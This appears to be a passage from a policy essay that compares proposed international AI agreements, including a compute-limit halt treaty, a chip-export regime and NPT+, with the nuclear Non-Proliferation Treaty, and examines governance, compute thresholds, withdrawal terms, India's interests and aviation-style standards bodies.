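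A ban that sets the same limits for everyone can still be unequal in who runs it. In the first draft, a 15-member council governs the treaty, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. In their later version, Scher and colleagues replace the council with a body that starts with only the United States and China and may add others, so two governments would initially decide the limits for every party. They argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve changes.

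Conditional access has a similar weakness, because the countries that control the supply set the conditions. Belfield accepts that critics may call his agreement an unfair divide, as they do the NPT, and expects that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. The complaint is weaker against his agreement than against the NPT, because Saudi Arabia could qualify by passing a law, while India could not change the date of its first bomb test, which came after the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967.

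### Rivals first or allies first

The NPT began as a deal between enemies, who then brought in their allies. NPT+ and the draft treaty would have to follow the same order, since neither can work if the United States or China opposes it.

Belfield thinks China is unlikely to join the agency he proposes because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He would therefore start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make the chips. The nearest Cold War parallel is CoCom, which did not need Soviet agreement. Western governments used this committee until 1994 to keep strategic goods from communist countries.

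This makes the Secure Chips Agreement much easier to start but limits what it can achieve, because one of the two leading countries would stay outside both the safety rules and the chip market. Belfield replies that existing export controls already shut China out, and that his agreement would at least give it a way back in. That is true, but Beijing would have to submit to inspectors from an agency its rivals had set up, and the Soviet Union refused something similar in 1946.

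MIRI also argues that a halt does not need every country to join, provided the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud services. But the coalition Scher and colleagues have in mind includes China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

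### Lines that have to move

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and that definition has not needed revision. The proposed AI agreements set their limits in terms of hardware or computation, which keep changing.

The draft treaty requires governments to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and it lets an international agency monitor or pause them. It bans larger runs, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology if two-thirds of the council approve. Governments must also move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into a monitored facility.

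The two limits fit together reasonably well. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could break the main limit quickly with an unmonitored cluster. But the main limit is below the compute used to train the best freely available models today. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The treaty would forbid companies to train models like those again, but existing copies would remain on thousands of hard drives.

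Belfield would control only the newest chips, by his estimate about one in 400,000 of all chips. Almost no computer users would be affected, and the threshold would rise automatically as manufacturers improve their products. He also relies on newer chips quickly making older ones uncompetitive, so that stockpiling is of little use and countries continue to depend on suppliers, much as reactor operators do for fresh fuel. But better algorithms let older chips do more, and he grants that big gains in efficiency or in training across scattered sites would make his proposals "much less motivating".

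Existing chips are a problem for every design. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some, so they propose using police and intelligence agencies to find them.

### Rules that tighten quickly

The nuclear rules took 29 years to develop from the NPT to the Additional Protocol, and each government could refuse the Protocol's stricter inspections. The draft AI treaty is meant to allow changes within days. The head of the agency may lower a compute limit at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, by consensus if possible or by majority vote if 24 hours of talks do not produce consensus. Amending the main text is much harder, as it is under the NPT, because any party can block an amendment by objecting.

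Without some arrangement of this kind, a compute limit would be out of date almost from the start. But it would require each signatory to accept limits that eight foreign governments could later tighten against its wishes, and the members of the NPT never accepted anything like that.

The draft also bans or controls research that would make AI models more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would otherwise get around a compute limit and eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. The restriction follows from their premises, but it abandons the part of the NPT that scientists found easiest to accept, which is that the treaty controls nuclear material and leaves university physics alone.

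Belfield's agreement would harden in four stages:

1. Six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, report every transfer of the newest chips to a registry.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it passes on, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips, such as a test of where a chip is, based on how long it takes to answer a coded message.
4. Members refuse chips to countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

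The first two stages could begin under existing export controls, without a new treaty. This design therefore comes closest to the nuclear pattern of starting with weak rules and strengthening them over time, and it depends least on a single moment of political will.

### Five years, four months and the right to leave

Three of the five designs have no clause on duration or exit, but their members would not be free to leave at will. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if every party consents, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be grounds for leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks an outsider about to overtake the members might count as such a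 change.

Finke recommends that a limit on training compute last five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions under which developers could safely go further, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it. He borrows the idea of settling details later from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. Binding limits came only after that convention, but his agreement would impose them from the first day.

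A fixed term is easy to verify, and diplomats know how to use one. Finke also notes that companies expecting the limit to end can prepare for a sprint, and that lobbyists know exactly when to press. Another problem is that if efficiency triples every year, a constant limit would in effect be 243 times looser by the end of a five-year term, so most of the relaxation would have happened before the parties met to discuss it.

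Scher and colleagues instead object that five years may be too short, since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe. They want a halt that could last decades but that world leaders could lift early. The choice between these positions resembles the one in 1995, when the weaker states gave up their chance to reopen the NPT. Finke's version is safer for a government that doubts the leading states' good faith, because those states would have to ask for its consent again.

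The texts differ most on withdrawal. The NPT requires three months' notice (Finke's appendix wrongly gives six). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, requires six months and would take effect after only two ratifications. Finke suggests four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre, because he wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up.

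His reasoning applies less well to protecting members against one another than to protecting a member against outsiders. A government could build its data centres first, then give notice and start training four months later. Four months is more than half the usual gap between American and Chinese models, so the other members could lose much of any lead they had before they were free to respond.

The draft treaty makes withdrawal almost useless. Under Article XV, a country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves. This closes the loophole North Korea used when it left the NPT and kept its nuclear facilities. The rule could work against a small country with imported chips, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to give up their data centres after deciding that their supreme interests required them to leave.

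A state that left would also stay exposed to the draft treaty's Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty, any party may sabotage or bomb the project as a last resort, and the other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the institute's later draft as a way to avoid war, because it gives frightened governments inspections, dispute procedures and sanctions to use first. That defence has some force, since states might attack with or without a treaty. But the strikes on Iran disrupted inspections there, and this clause would approve such strikes in advance.

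### What India would give up

India refused to join the NPT partly because China had nuclear weapons and would keep them. In AI, India has good engineers and a huge market but no company at the frontier. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme meant to give local developers shared access to at least 10,000 AI chips.

If all of these were H100s in one cluster, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is enough to train a strong model but not one at today's frontier. The designs would affect that plan very differently.

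- Under the Secure Chips Agreement, India could go ahead. It would have to regulate frontier training, track its chips and let the agency check, and a run of this size would fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that Belfield describes as the emerging standard for scrutiny.
- Under NPT+, India would have to give up any attempt to reach the frontier and use other countries' models.
- Under the draft treaty, the cluster would reach the legal limit for one training run in about three days. Inspectors would watch it for the rest of the year while it ran existing models or trained small ones.

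India's answer would also depend on China. NPT+ would probably make China one of the privileged few, which is the arrangement India rejected in 1968. A universal ban would at least bind China, although the first draft reserves council seats for China, Britain and France, while India would have to win election to two-year terms. An allied chip agreement without China would suit India best if the allies counted it as one of them, which they have not always done. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 partners buy American AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

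An offer on AI could be more specific than the promise of nuclear help in Article IV of the NPT. Exporters could commit to selling a set number of chips a year at the market price, for use in data centres in India. Belfield mentions chips whose connections to one another are restricted, so that they can run models but are hard to join into a large training cluster. Exporters could send these even to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips.

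The offer would also have to cover access to the best models. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that excluded countries use them over the internet, which requires little of the leaders and can start at once. But the supplier can end that access, as Washington's order to Anthropic showed in June 2026. The promise might be credible if a copy of the weights were kept in a secure data centre in India, or if several governments had to agree before anyone switched a service off. Washington would resist the first for fear of theft and the second because it would lose control over an American company's product.

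An AI agreement could include an equivalent of the NPT's Article IV, and it could be more valuable than the original. The leaders would also have to give up more, because India would get part of the capability that the rule exists to contain. India also has reason to hold out, since it eventually gained access to nuclear trade without joining the NPT.

Brazil would probably weigh the same offer differently. It has no neighboring nuclear-armed rival, so it would care more about the price and supply of chips than about who else had signed. It has long refused stricter nuclear inspections, which suggests that it would want the leading countries to accept the same inspectors.

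### Aviation and telecommunications as the better model

Other critics would model AI agreements on the bodies that set technical standards instead. The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards for airliners, pilots and airports, and it audits how governments apply them. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards for networks. Neither body divides countries into those that may have the technology and those that may not.

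Advocates of modeling AI agreements on aviation or telephone rules rather than nuclear treaties base their case on AI's ordinary uses. Horowitz and Kahn's description of AI as a general-purpose technology fits aircraft and telephones better than bombs. Companies want common rules because meeting one standard costs less than meeting dozens. Poorer countries have a vote under such agreements. Governments can also begin with what they already understand, without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is near.

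Robert Trager and others made such a proposal in 2023, as Belfield recounts. Their International AI Organisation would certify that each jurisdiction regulates AI properly and leave it to inspect its own companies. Besides aviation, they modeled it on the shipping regulator and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force is a useful precedent for today's few AI leaders because the G7 countries founded it in 1989 and wrote rules that most of the world now follows, but undergo the same evaluations as everyone else.

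Trager also co-wrote the paper describing NPT+ with two others. They think a standard nearly enforces itself when everyone gains by doing the same thing, as with radio frequencies, but needs penalties when one party can gain by cheating while the others comply. They expect the race for military and economic power to make penalties necessary for advanced AI. Governments also tend to exempt their own security services from standards. The 1944 convention on civil aviation, for instance, does not apply to military aircraft.

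The two approaches differ less than either side suggests. Aviation standards carry penalties too, since the United States bars airlines based in countries whose safety oversight it finds inadequate. This makes landing rights conditional, much as Belfield's agreement would make access to chips conditional, and he regards the difference between the approaches as one of degree. Standards would probably suit most commercial AI products, because a firm that wants customers in Europe or America has to meet the rules there.

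The comparison with aviation does not hold for open-weight models. Officials can ground an unsafe airliner when it lands, but anyone who has downloaded an unsafe model can run it without permission. A standards body could therefore do little about one unless governments had controlled its training first.
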